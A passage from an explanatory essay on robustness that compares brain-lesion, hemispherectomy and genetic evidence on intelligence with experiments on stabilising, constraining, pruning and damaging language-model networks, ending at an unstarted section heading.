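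Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand system tended to lose more fluid intelligence (a correlation of −0.30), while damage to language regions was almost unrelated to the loss (0.04). The pattern was reversed for fluency in producing words. The first correlation is reliable but accounts for only about 9% of the variation in loss, so two patients with equal damage could lose very different amounts.

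*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) used a larger sample and a 12-item version of Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of shapes.

| Site of damage | People | Average score out of 12 | Shortfall, in standard deviations of the healthy group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165 | 8.67 | – |
| Right frontal | 77 | 6.49 | 0.9 |
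| Left frontal | 69 | 7.71 | 0.4 |
| Left side, outside the frontal lobe | 39 | 8.00 | 0.3 |
| Right side, outside the frontal lobe | 42 | 8.14 | 0.2 |

Only the patients with frontal damage scored significantly worse than healthy people after adjusting for age and reading ability. Even among those with damage on the right side, just 43% scored more than 1.5 standard deviations below the healthy average.

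Cipolotti and colleagues also reported that damage to the multiple-demand system had no effect. This seems to contradict Woolgar and colleagues, but the disagreement may be smaller than it looks, partly because the two groups measured the damage differently. Woolgar's group used the volume of the system that a lesion destroyed, whereas Cipolotti's group used the percentage of the lesion that lay inside the system. On Cipolotti's measure, a lesion of 2 cubic centimetres wholly inside the system scores 100%, while one of 40 cubic centimetres that is half inside scores only 50%, although it destroys ten times as much of the system. Cipolotti's group also compared patients who had any damage to the system with those who had none, but only 23 patients had none.

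In *Cognition disconnected* (August 2026), Sozer, Griffis and colleagues studied 473 patients and linked *g* to a different region, where the left temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, and to white matter on the left. The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. They used 23 measures, several of them verbal, while Raven's matrices use shapes. Cipolotti's group had also excluded patients with serious language or perception problems, who often have damage towards the back of the brain. Some of the apparent tolerance of such damage may come from excluding the patients it harmed most.

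The studies agree that the location of damage matters but disagree on which location matters most. Two of them found that damage to the connections between regions goes with lower *g*. That makes communication between regions necessary for intelligence, but it doesn't show that intelligence depends on *restricting* communication. Abilities also differ in how well they survive brain damage. Sozer and colleagues did not map crystallised intelligence, which includes vocabulary and general knowledge, partly because researchers think it largely withstands damage. In a smaller study, *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, patients with frontal damage scored about half a standard deviation below healthy people on fluid intelligence but 1.3 standard deviations below on verbal fluency.

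### Living with one hemisphere

Some people lose far more tissue and keep most of their abilities. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of the brain to stop severe epilepsy. *Hemihydranencephaly*, an article about people who lose a hemisphere before birth, cites a series of 71 children whose cognitive performance changed little after they had the operation at an average age of seven. *The role of early immunotherapy in Rasmussen's encephalitis* describes a more recent series of 44 patients, 64% of whom had stable cognition afterwards.

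"Stable" in these reports means similar to before surgery, when many patients already had serious difficulties. The hemisphere that surgeons removed was also diseased, and its seizures could disrupt the healthy one. In *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy*, six patients (26%) had significant cognitive impairment at their last follow-up, most of whom had been severely affected before the operation. Two others had finished university. The surgeons had no standardised scores for any of them.

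Scores from other groups look encouraging but come from selected patients. *Reorganization of the Social Brain in Individuals with Only One Intact Cerebral Hemisphere* reports an average IQ of about 94 for three adults who had lost the use of the right hemisphere, compared with 99 for four healthy adults. The gap was wider on perceptual tasks (84 against 94.5) than on verbal ones. All three patients had completed high school, so they hardly represent everyone who has the operation. *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect* began with 34 patients but dropped nine who could not complete the brain scans.

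These results still rule out a simple relation between the amount of tissue lost and the loss of intelligence. An adult with a small right frontal lesion can do worse than someone who has lived with one hemisphere since childhood. The obvious difference is time. A young brain can develop around the loss, and the disease has often shifted functions to the other hemisphere over the years before surgery. An adult brain that is injured suddenly has no such chance to adapt beforehand. The two hemispheres also aren't duplicates. If they were, damage to one frontal lobe would do little harm while the other was intact.

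### Many small variants and single broken genes

People's genes differ much as the parameters of the crab circuit do. Geneticists have compared hundreds of thousands of people and found more than 200 regions of the genome where common variants are associated with slightly higher or lower intelligence scores. A single variant typically shifts the score by only a fraction of an IQ point, but the effects add up. Suppose there are 1,000 independent variants, each adding 0.3 points per copy and each present in half of all copies of the gene. Since everyone has two copies, these variants alone would spread people's scores with a standard deviation of about 6.7 points.

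By contrast, disrupting a single gene can cause intellectual disability, which involves an IQ below about 70 and difficulty with everyday life. Geneticists know of well over a thousand such genes among the roughly 20,000 that code for proteins. Losing one of the two working copies of *SYNGAP1*, a gene that helps regulate connections between neurons, is enough to cause it. In phenylketonuria, both copies of the gene for a liver enzyme are faulty, so an amino acid that the enzyme normally breaks down builds up and harms the developing brain. A special diet started soon after birth largely prevents this harm.

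The brain tolerates thousands of small genetic differences, but a single large one can severely disrupt it. The tolerance is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because selection tends to keep harmful variants from becoming common. A variant that lowered its carriers' IQ by 30 points would probably also reduce how many children they had, so it would rarely spread widely.

Single-gene disorders also show a limit of redundancy. A faulty gene affects every cell that needs it, so similar neurons all have the same fault and cannot compensate for one another. In this respect a gene resembles the shared protocols that Doyle and Csete described, on which everything else depends.

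### A different design or a broken one?

Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, asked whether people of low ability have a different design from people of high ability or a damaged version of the same one. She was answering an argument that AI would pass quickly through the human range of intelligence because the least and most able human brains are almost identical. She compared brains to rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A car with a broken fuel tank is slow, but it contains nearly all the design work of a fast one, so fixing it might take an afternoon, while designing a fast car from scratch might take two centuries.

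Grace argued that harmful mutations could produce a wide range of human ability no matter how hard it is to design a better brain. She did not claim to know how much of the actual range they explain. Single-gene disorders fit the analogy of a car with a broken fuel tank fairly well, particularly phenylketonuria, where one missing enzyme spoils an otherwise workable design. Common variants fit it less well, because they are more like slightly different settings on a hundred valves, which neither break the car nor change its design.

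The analogy also makes repair look too easy. A mechanic can get a car running again by replacing its fuel tank, but correcting the original fault does not by itself restore normal function to a brain that has already developed abnormally. This is why the phenylketonuria diet works best if it starts before the damage occurs.

Grace added that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living person's. A reader objected that the two differ in the most important respect, the movement of electrical impulses. She agreed, and said her point was that surface similarity in structure is not enough. This again raises the problem of what counts as a small change, because two brains can be anatomically similar and still differ about as much as possible in what they do.

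### Minsky's four ways to survive damage

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, considered how a mind could keep working after injury in *Robustness and Recovery*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*. He described the mind as a collection of simple "agents" and suggested four possibilities:

- **Duplication.** Several agents in different places can each do the same job.
- **Self-repair.** The body replaces lost parts. Minsky thought this could explain little of the brain's robustness, because new cells would lack the connections that the old ones had learned.
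- **Distributed processes.** Each part contributes a little to many functions, so losing a few parts slightly impairs many functions and destroys none.
- **Accumulation.** As an agent learns, it collects several subagents that achieve its goal in different ways. If some fail, others can still do the job, and damage may hardly show until the reserves are nearly gone.

For duplication, he calculated that if every function had ten copies and an accident destroyed half of all agents, the chance of losing any particular function would be below one in a thousand. But a mind has many functions, and with 1,000 of them, the chance of losing at least one is about 62%. The calculation also assumes that damage is random, but a stroke destroys neighbouring tissue, so the distance between copies matters a lot.

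Accumulation is degeneracy that a mind acquires by learning, and it matches the crab circuits better than duplication does. Purely distributed processing fits the lesion studies poorly, because under it the site of an injury should matter much less than its size. None of Minsky's four mechanisms is a constraint on how components interact. He could therefore explain much of the mind's robustness without such a constraint, although his supervising agents must at least be able to detect when a subagent has failed.

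A commenter on LessWrong objected that brains are robust only to problems an animal is likely to meet, such as ageing or internal bleeding. The commenter was worried about emulations, which are detailed copies of a brain running on a computer. Their operators could make changes that evolution would have had no reason to protect against, because no ancestor ever faced them. The commenter also thought that a couple of pills or a small tumour could overturn a pacifist's convictions, changing the person's aims but leaving their competence intact.

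The objection seems wrong in its strict form, because robustness to familiar disturbances can evidently extend to some unfamiliar ones. Haley and colleagues chose acidities outside the range that crabs normally meet in the ocean. In related species, blood pH falls by about 0.016 units for each degree of warming, so this crab's full temperature range, from 3 to 24°C, would shift its blood pH by about a third of a unit. The circuits generally tolerated a drop of 1.7 units. The removal of a hemisphere is also an unfamiliar disturbance, since no human ancestor survived it.

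Long exposure to a disturbance doesn't guarantee protection against it either. Mutations have occurred since life began, yet single faulty genes still cause severe disability. Selection can remove the individuals that a disturbance harms instead of making later generations tolerant of it. The commenter's practical worry therefore still holds, since evidence that a brain withstands injury and acid gives little idea of how an emulation would respond if someone edited its memories or sped up some of its neurons.

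### Keeping one's rank

In 1932 nearly every eleven-year-old in Scotland took the same intelligence test. The psychologist Ian Deary and his colleagues later traced some of them and gave them the test again. Among about 100 people retested at 77, those who had done well as children tended to do well again, and the correlation between the two scores was roughly 0.6.

This is stability of relative position, which is different from withstanding damage. If everybody's score fell by 20 points, the correlation would still be perfect. The measure also can't be applied to a single mind or machine, because rank exists only within a population. And the sample left out people who had died or were too ill to attend, including many of those whose brains had suffered most.

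### Three explanations for an unchanged score

Suppose a patient has a stroke towards the back of the brain and solves puzzles as well as before. The unchanged score is equally consistent with four explanations. Another region of the same kind may have taken over (redundancy), or a different kind of region may now solve the puzzles in a different way (degeneracy). Limits on interaction may have kept the damage from disturbing the regions needed for the puzzles. Or the lost tissue may never have contributed to solving them.

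Lesion studies are poorly suited to detecting degeneracy, because it shows only in people who have lost both of two unlike parts. Cipolotti and colleagues included only patients with damage on one side of the brain, and Woolgar and colleagues excluded anyone whose lesion covered both frontal and posterior regions. These choices make it easier to say what a region does, but they remove many of the patients who have lost two candidate parts. Strokes and tumours also tend to damage the same neighbouring areas together, so it can be hard to tell which area mattered.

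Hemispherotomy, a form of epilepsy surgery, is the nearest thing to a direct test of constraint in people. The surgeon leaves much of the diseased hemisphere in place but cuts its connections to the rest of the brain. Of the 22 patients in the final sample of *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect*, 91% had been free of seizures for at least a year. Cutting connections can therefore stop a seizure from reaching healthy tissue. But the operation tightens a constraint in a brain that was already failing, and no surgeon would loosen the constraints in a healthy brain as an experiment. Researchers can do that in an artificial network, where they can also delete any two parts together.

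## Training experiments that constrain how parts of a network interact

A language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer receives a long list of numbers, called the signal, and passes a changed version to the next. During training, another signal, the gradient, travels back from the last layer to the first and determines how much each weight should change. Both signals go through every layer, so if the layers tend to enlarge or shrink them even slightly, the effect compounds.

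Small changes to a signal compound as it passes through a network's layers. If each of 60 layers multiplies the signal by 1.1, it ends up about 300 times its original size (1.1⁶⁰ ≈ 304). If each multiplies it by 0.9, less than a five-hundredth is left. When every layer multiplies the signal by the same factor, it keeps its original size only if that factor is exactly 1.

Two standard features of modern networks limit this growth, and both restrict how layers affect one another. The first is the residual connection, which makes a layer add its result to the signal it received instead of replacing it. This gives *xₗ₊₁* = *xₗ* + *F*(*xₗ*), where *xₗ* is the signal entering layer *l* and *F* is the layer's own computation. After many layers the signal is the original plus everything the layers have added, so the original always has a path with a gain of exactly 1. But residual connections don't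 limit how much the layers add. If each layer added a copy of its input, the signal would double at every layer, and 60 layers would multiply it by about 10¹⁸.

A normalization layer rescales the numbers it receives to a standard size. The usual kind subtracts their average and divides by their typical spread, so 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and so do 200, 400 and 600. In most current language models, each layer normalizes its own copy of the shared signal before using it. Earlier layers can therefore change the pattern of numbers a layer works with, but not their overall size.

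### Four streams with and without a limit

Hyper-connections, a design from 2024, replace the residual connection's single shared signal with several parallel ones, usually four, called streams. Learned weights combine the streams into an input for each layer and distribute the layer's output among them. A four-by-four matrix also mixes the streams with one another, and the original design does not limit the matrix's entries.

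In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that the mixing accounted for most of the improvement in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. But the original signal no longer has a path with a gain of 1, because it passes through every layer's mixing matrix. They trained a model of this kind with 27 billion weights, and around step 12,000 its loss surged and its gradients became erratic. The worst-case gain through the combined matrices peaked near 3,000. A gain of about 1.14 per layer would produce that over 60 layers.

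They then allowed only mixing matrices with no negative entries, in which every row and every column sums to 1. For example, if each of two streams keeps 90% of its own value and takes 10% of the other's, values of 10 and 20 become 11 and 19. Because the rows sum to 1, each new value is a weighted average of the old ones and cannot exceed the largest. The total stays at 30 because the columns sum to 1. The column rule also limits the gradient, which passes through the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped.

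Products of such matrices keep the property. Let **A** and **B** be two of them, and let **1** be a column of ones. The rows of **B** sum to 1, so **B1** = **1**. Then (**AB**)**1** = **A**(**B1**) = **A1** = **1**, so the rows of **AB** also sum to 1. Multiplying by a row of ones on the left proves the same for the columns. Each entry of **AB** is a sum of products of non-negative numbers, so it is also non-negative. The same argument extends to any number of layers. The property is closed under composition, as Wilson wanted rationality to be, but it concerns only the size of a signal.

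The worst-case gain fell from nearly 3,000 to about 1.6. Xie and colleagues compared three models of the same size on eight tests:

| Test | Ordinary residual connection | Unconstrained mixing | Constrained mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
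| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |
| Average | 53.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 |

The unstable model still beat the ordinary one on every test. On average, letting the streams interact added 3.6 points, and constraining that interaction added another 0.9. A model of this size can evidently still work with a signal gain of 3,000, so the constraint looks much less important from the benchmark scores alone than from the signal measurements.

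This is close to the test needed for the strong claim, but the constrained design also differs from the original in other ways. It calculates its mixing weights from all four streams together, while the original calculates them for each stream separately. It also forbids negative weights where layers read from and write to the streams. Each design has only one score, so the 0.9-point difference could partly reflect these changes or ordinary variation between training runs.

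The constraint can also make the streams redundant. In the two-stream example, the difference between the streams shrinks by a fifth at every layer. Over 60 layers it would almost vanish unless the layers kept creating new differences. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) shows that the mixing acts only on the differences between streams, while their average behaves exactly as in an ordinary residual network. *oHC* (2026) replaces the averaging with rotations, which preserve the overall size of the signal without pulling the streams together. Products of rotations are rotations, so this property also holds across multiple layers.

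### Replication and much larger models

In *mHC-lite*, Yang and Gao (2026) reimplemented the three designs in small models with 45 to 360 million weights. Unconstrained mixing beat the ordinary residual connection on both text collections in the models with 6 and 12 layers, but the advantage disappeared with 24 layers. On one collection, the final losses at 24 layers were 3.242 for the ordinary design, 3.248 for unconstrained mixing and 3.198 for constrained mixing (lower is better). This fits the idea that small gains in signal strength compound with depth, although the larger models differed in more than depth and every run lasted only 10,000 steps.

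Yang and Gao also found that the constraint holds only approximately. DeepSeek's method makes all the entries positive, then alternately divides the columns and rows by their sums, 20 times. Twenty rounds are sometimes too few, and in the 24-layer model some column sums of the combined matrix were off by as much as 220%. Xie and colleagues averaged their measurements over all the tokens (pieces of text) in a sequence, which Yang and Gao argue can hide extreme cases.

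They therefore built each matrix as a weighted average of the 24 possible ways to reorder four streams, which satisfies the constraint exactly. The gradients became slightly more stable, but the losses hardly changed, with the exact version slightly better in some comparisons and slightly worse in others. At this size, training benefited from approximately satisfying the constraint, and enforcing it exactly added little. A proof about 60 layers still needs the exact version, because small violations can compound just as small gains do.

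DeepSeek (2026) has since used the constrained design in a far larger model, DeepSeek-V4, which comes in versions with 284 billion weights in 43 layers and 1.6 trillion weights in 61 layers. Training was still unstable, with repeated spikes in the loss, and returning to an earlier copy of the model helped only temporarily.

DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the model's "experts", subnetworks, only a few of which process each token. The router, which chooses the experts, seemed to make the problem worse. Engineers capped certain values inside the experts at 10. When a spike occurred, they also rewound training a short way and had the router choose experts using a slightly older copy of the weights. Using the older copy broke a loop in which the router and the rest of the network kept reacting to each other's latest changes. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why these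 remedies work.

These results give some support to both sides of the original dispute. The proof covered the mixing of streams, but trouble arose in an interaction it did not cover, much as Loosemore would have expected. The engineers also found the remedies by experiment, his preferred method. In favor of the other side, both remedies restrict interaction, one by limiting the size of values and the other by delaying a link.

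### Joining modules that are stable on their own

Designers can get a stronger guarantee if they build the whole network for it. Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine did this in *RNNs of RNNs*, using conditions from contraction theory under which the effect of the systems' starting states still fades after they are joined. They built each network from small recurrent modules, whose outputs feed back into them over time. The modules had fixed, random internal weights that met a stability condition. Training adjusted the connections between modules and the input and output weights, and every connection between modules had a return link that opposed it.

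One task was to recognise handwritten digits from their pixels, presented one at a time in a scrambled order. A network of 24 modules with 32 units each scored 96.7%. When the researchers removed the constraint on the connections and trained the same kind of network again, it scored 47.0%. Because the parts and the task were the same, this is unusually direct evidence that the constraint helped the network learn. It is not evidence that the constraint made the network more stable, because the researchers did not compare how the trained networks responded to disturbance. An ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, scored 97.9% without such a constraint, so the task does not require one.

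The best networks kept only about 3% of the possible links within each module, or one or two per unit. Weakening those links without changing their number made performance worse. The researchers concluded that sparse wiring helps partly because it allows the remaining links to be strong while the module stays stable. This resembles the trade-off in May's rule, where a system with fewer links per part can have stronger links and still be stable.

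It is harder to judge how much the guarantee reduces accuracy. On a more difficult task, recognising colour photographs pixel by pixel, the best constrained network scored 65.7% and a design called S4 scored 91.1%. But S4 had 7.9 million weights, compared with 130,000 in the constrained network. A transformer with half a million weights scored 62.2%, so the constrained network did well for its size. These figures don't show whether a constrained network as large as S4 would match its score.

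### What a guarantee cost a language model

A Lipschitz bound limits how sensitive a network is to its input. If the bound is 10, changing the input by some amount changes the output by at most ten times that amount. When layers follow one another, their bounds multiply, so a network built from bounded layers is always bounded, but its bound can be enormous. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that a transformer's attention layers, which let each token draw information from others, have no finite bound if the signal can grow without limit.

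In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues changed the attention layers, removed normalization and limited every weight matrix throughout training. They also replaced the usual residual sum with a weighted average of each layer's input and result, so that a stack of layers that each had a Lipschitz bound of 1 would also have a bound of 1. They tested models with 145 million weights on predicting the next token in internet text.

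| Model | Guaranteed bound | Correct predictions | Largest internal value observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Tight limits on weights | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Looser limits | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Loosest limits, four times as much training text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| No normalization and no limits | None | Training failed | – |

Getting a meaningful guarantee reduced the model's accuracy by nearly half. The model that matched the standard design had a bound too large to rule out anything worrying, yet its largest internal value was about a thousandth of the standard model's. The bound assumes that every layer amplifies the signal as much as it can, which seems never to happen in practice. So the limits on weights kept the signal small even when they didn't provide a useful guarantee. Loosemore said something similar about his own design, that it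 might be far more reliable than anyone could prove.

Training diverged in a run that used the same architecture as the constrained models but put no limits on the weights, so stable training depended on the constraint in this experiment.

In smaller experiments, the guarantee took away much less performance. Newhouse and colleagues trained two simple image classifiers, one with a bound of about 15 and the other with a bound of about 7,600. Both classified about 45% of unaltered pictures correctly, but the one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy when the pictures were slightly altered to cause mistakes. The two classifiers were trained by different procedures, which may account for some of the difference. The result is also evidence about the stability of a finished network rather than of its training. A small transformer trained on Shakespeare with a bound below 2 beat a published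 baseline, although the researchers suspected that the baseline had not been carefully tuned.

Earlier work on a design called LipsFormer had suggested that bounded layers could replace many of the usual aids to stable training. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, repeats the LipsFormer paper's claim that such bounds matter more for stable training than normalization or learning-rate warmup. But LipsFormer does not limit the weights once training begins. In Newhouse and colleagues' comparison, it predicted 30.1% of tokens correctly and ended with a Lipschitz bound of 10¹³⁰.

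### Replacing normalization

Newhouse and colleagues' models trained without normalization because limits on the weights served the same purpose. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a simpler substitute, replacing each normalization layer with the function tanh(α*x*), where α is a number the network learns. They had noticed that normalization layers in trained networks leave about 99% of values roughly in proportion to one another and squash the rare extreme ones. The tanh function has a similar effect because it is almost a straight line for small inputs and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones. Learned scaling factors are then applied to the output, as they are after normalization.

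They trained language models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion weights in both versions. At every size, average scores on 15 tests were identical to three decimal places, and training losses differed by no more than 0.01. Results for images, speech and DNA were also similar. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports a search for better functions of this type, which found one that outperforms both normalization and tanh in several fields. This function also levels off for extreme inputs.

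These results show that large networks don't need normalization layers, but the networks still limit the size of signals. In one respect tanh restricts interaction more than normalization does, because it acts on each number in a token's signal separately. Normalization divides all of those numbers by the same quantity, so one extreme number shrinks the others.

It is less clear whether a network could work without any such limit. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) cites toy language models that Nabeshima trained from scratch without normalization, but predicts that this would work only for small models. If so, the need for a limit grows with the size of the network. Normalization, tanh and limits on weights can each meet that need, so it would be wrong to credit the stability of large networks to any one of them.

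### Is a constraint needed after learning?

Normalization seems to be partly like the wooden frame under a stone arch, which is needed only until the last stone is in place and the stones hold one another up. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes removing the normalization layers from GPT-2 models that had been trained with them, including the largest version. The models could work without these layers, though developers still train the most capable language models with normalization.

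*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) gradually replaces normalization layers with fixed multiplications, which engineers can then merge into the neighbouring weights. The main version keeps the final normalization layer because it anchors the overall size of the signal. Other experiments remove this layer too and test whether another kind of anchor can replace it.

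One explanation is that training adjusted the weights to produce signals of a suitable size. If so, the constraint explains how the network became stable, but it doesn't keep the network stable while it runs.

A network may lose some protection when fixed multiplications replace its normalization layers. A normalization layer adjusts to the size of each signal, whereas a fixed multiplication applies the same scaling however large the signal is. The two versions could therefore perform equally well on familiar text but differ on strange inputs, after damage or during further training. A mind that never stops learning might need to keep its normalization.

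### Close to the edge

The idea that useful computation happens near the boundary between order and chaos seems to conflict with all this constraint. In an untrained network with random weights, the boundary is where each layer has a gain of about 1, meaning that it roughly preserves the size of the differences between signals. If each layer shrinks the differences, then after 60 layers almost every input produces the same output, and the network cannot distinguish a cat from a car. If each layer enlarges them, two almost identical pictures of a cat produce unrelated outputs.

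Researchers have studied a similar boundary in large random recurrent networks since the 1980s. In the standard model, the boundary is May's threshold for a system in which every part affects every other. Activity dies away below it and becomes chaotic above it.

The conflict therefore largely disappears. A gain of 1 is the boundary, and residual connections hold the main path through a network at that value. Constrained mixing does the same for the average of the streams. In these designs, constraint stops a network from drifting far to either side of the boundary. The language model with a bound of 10 was very steady but predicted text badly, possibly because its constraint pushed it too far towards order.

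In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein trained a tiny network many times with slightly different settings, such as how large a step each layer takes when it learns. Some settings led to successful training, and others made the error grow without limit. The boundary between the two was a fractal, with new detail at every magnification over more than ten powers of ten. Near this boundary, a setting may fail even if very similar settings work.

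This result supports the view that large systems are unpredictable less than it seems to, because the network was very small. It had 16 hidden neurons and 272 weights, according to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025). Sohl-Dickstein also found fractal boundaries when the network had only one example to learn. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produces them with a single adjustable number, by adding ripples to the error that training is meant to reduce. Fractal boundaries come from repeating a nonlinear step many times, which a system can do without having many interacting parts.

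*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* reports similar boundaries for the kind of transformer used in language models. The exact shape of these boundaries matters less to an engineer who can stay well away from them. None of these maps shows that the most capable networks lie on the boundary.

*Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025) varied the complexity of language models' training data but not the coupling between the network's parts. The researchers trained the models on patterns from simple grids of cells, similar to the Game of Life but in one dimension. Some rules produce repetition, some produce apparent randomness, and others produce something in between. Models trained on more complex patterns generally did better on later reasoning and chess tasks, and the researchers conjecture that creating intelligence may require only exposure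 to complexity. The results don't show how a network's parts need to interact, because a network could learn from complex patterns without its own parts interacting in complex ways.

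## Experiments that delete, compress or retrain parts of language models

Researchers can damage a trained language model far more precisely than anyone could damage a brain. They can delete a layer or a single weight, measure the result and then restore the original exactly. Many of these experiments had a practical aim, such as making models cheaper to run, but they also show which parts a model can do without.

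### Deleting or swapping one layer

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted one layer at a time from eight language models, or swapped it with its neighbour, without retraining the models. The damaged models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. Middle layers mattered least. Deleting or moving the first layer, however, ruined every model, and in some models swapping the last two layers had a similar effect.

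Lad and colleagues think the first layer finishes turning each token into numbers, so without it the later layers lack the information that identifies the token. They propose that a model works in four overlapping stages: it joins tokens into words and names, builds their meaning, turns the meaning into candidate predictions, and discards the unlikely ones. On this account, a model can lose a layer from the middle of a stage fairly safely because the neighbouring layers do similar work.

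However, swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. If neighbouring layers could replace each other, deleting one should have done no more harm than swapping two, so each layer probably contributes something of its own. The order of the layers seems to matter less.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports the same pattern. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error roughly equal to the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. The paper also describes a 2016 study by Veit and colleagues, in which image networks with residual connections still worked after losing a layer, but networks without them did not.

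That comparison comes close to testing the strong claim, because the two kinds of network differ in how their layers can affect one another. But it doesn't separate constraint from redundancy. A residual connection lets the signal pass either through a layer or around it, so a three-layer network with these connections contains 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes from start to finish. Deleting one layer leaves four. A network without residual connections has only one route, which passes through every layer. Lad and colleagues suspect that having many routes is part of the reason language models survive deletion, in which case the constraint works by creating redundancy.

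### Removing a large share of the layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. For each possible block, they measured the angle between the signal entering it and the signal leaving it, then removed the block with the smallest angle. A small angle means the block changes the signal little, so the next layer should receive almost the same input without it. They then "healed" the model with a small amount of further training on ordinary web text.

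Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, hardly changed until the researchers had removed a large share of a model's layers, then dropped abruptly to 25%, the score for guessing. The drop came after they had removed 45–55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, about 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Minsky expected this pattern from a mind with accumulated reserves.

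By contrast, the error in predicting web text after healing rose slowly and steadily, beginning with the first layers the researchers removed. Llama-2-70B also did worse on school mathematics and on a test of everyday situations after any amount of pruning. So a model missing a third of its layers can score almost as well as before on one test and clearly worse on another. The mathematics results also rule out the simplest explanation of the flat MMLU scores, which is that the deeper layers do nothing.

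*PIP* (2025) chooses layers by a different method and finds that perplexity rises at an increasing rate as more layers are removed. In OPT-6.7B, it rose from 13.2 to 15.6 with an eighth of the model removed, to 19.8 with 22% removed and to 35.3 with 31% removed. In a smaller model with 1.3 billion weights, perplexity rose almost sixfold with 29% removed, compared with less than threefold for the larger model at 31%. Gromov and colleagues also found that larger and deeper models generally tolerated pruning better. These results go against the argument that more components make a system more fragile, at least for this kind of damage.

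Llama-2 models could lose more than twice as large a share of their layers as Qwen models. Residual connections and normalization can't explain this difference, because both families have them. Spare capacity is a more promising explanation. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) estimates the "effective depth" of eight models from how the shared signal builds up through their layers. Models with a low effective depth for their number of layers could lose more layers before their perplexity rose substantially. This favours the spare-capacity explanation, but the comparison was exploratory and eight models are too few to settle the matter.

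The effects of healing, the extra training done after pruning, provide some evidence that the connections between layers matter too. Gromov and colleagues simply removed the deepest layers except the last. Without healing, the models did badly even when few layers were removed. After healing, they did about as well as models pruned by the more careful method. Gromov and colleagues concluded that healing repairs the connection between the layers on either side of the gap and does not teach the model new knowledge. Apparently, an intact layer can be useless if its input no longer has the right form.

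### Self-repair

Sometimes the remaining parts of a language model compensate for a missing one without retraining. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from language models that were recalling facts, and another attention layer often compensated for part of the missing layer's effect. The models had not been trained with dropout, a technique that switches off random parts during training, so nothing obvious in their training would have taught them to work with parts missing.

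McGrath and colleagues also found that late layers tend to lower the score of whichever token currently scores highest. Such a layer can appear to repair damage without detecting it. Suppose it always subtracts 30% of the top token's score. When damage lowers that score, the layer subtracts less, so the token's final score falls by only 70% of what the damage removed.

Normalization can have a similar side effect, because it divides the signal by its overall size. Suppose the signal has a strength of 6 in the direction of the right answer and 8 in another direction at right angles to it, for a total size of 10. Normalization turns the 6 into 0.6. Deleting a part that supplied 2 of the 6 would lower this to 0.4 if the total size stayed at 10. But the deletion also reduces the total size to about 8.9, so normalization turns the remaining 4 into about 0.45, which reverses almost a quarter of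 the drop.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tests this with an attention head (one of several units in an attention layer) in the model Pythia-160M. The head is in the last attention layer, so only the final normalization can respond to its removal. The test used the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect.

| What replaced the head's output | Share of these tokens on which normalization amplified the rest of the signal |
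|---|---|
| Its output on other text | 90.66% |
| Its average output | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

These figures show how often rescaling helped, not how much. Self-repair varies so much between cases that *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* calls it extremely difficult to summarise in one number. The paper divides the repair of each head into contributions from normalization, other attention heads and the layers that process each token separately. Normalization therefore causes some self-repair, but probably not all of it.

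Constraint explains the part of self-repair that is due to normalization, since a rule that limits the size of signals also happens to offset some damage. Compensation by another attention layer looks more like degeneracy, but it could also partly be rescaling, because each layer normalizes its own input. A good test would be to delete the same parts from two versions of GPT-2, one with its normalization layers and one with fixed multiplications in their place. Any self-repair that remained in the second version would need an explanation other than normalization.

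### Rounding the weights

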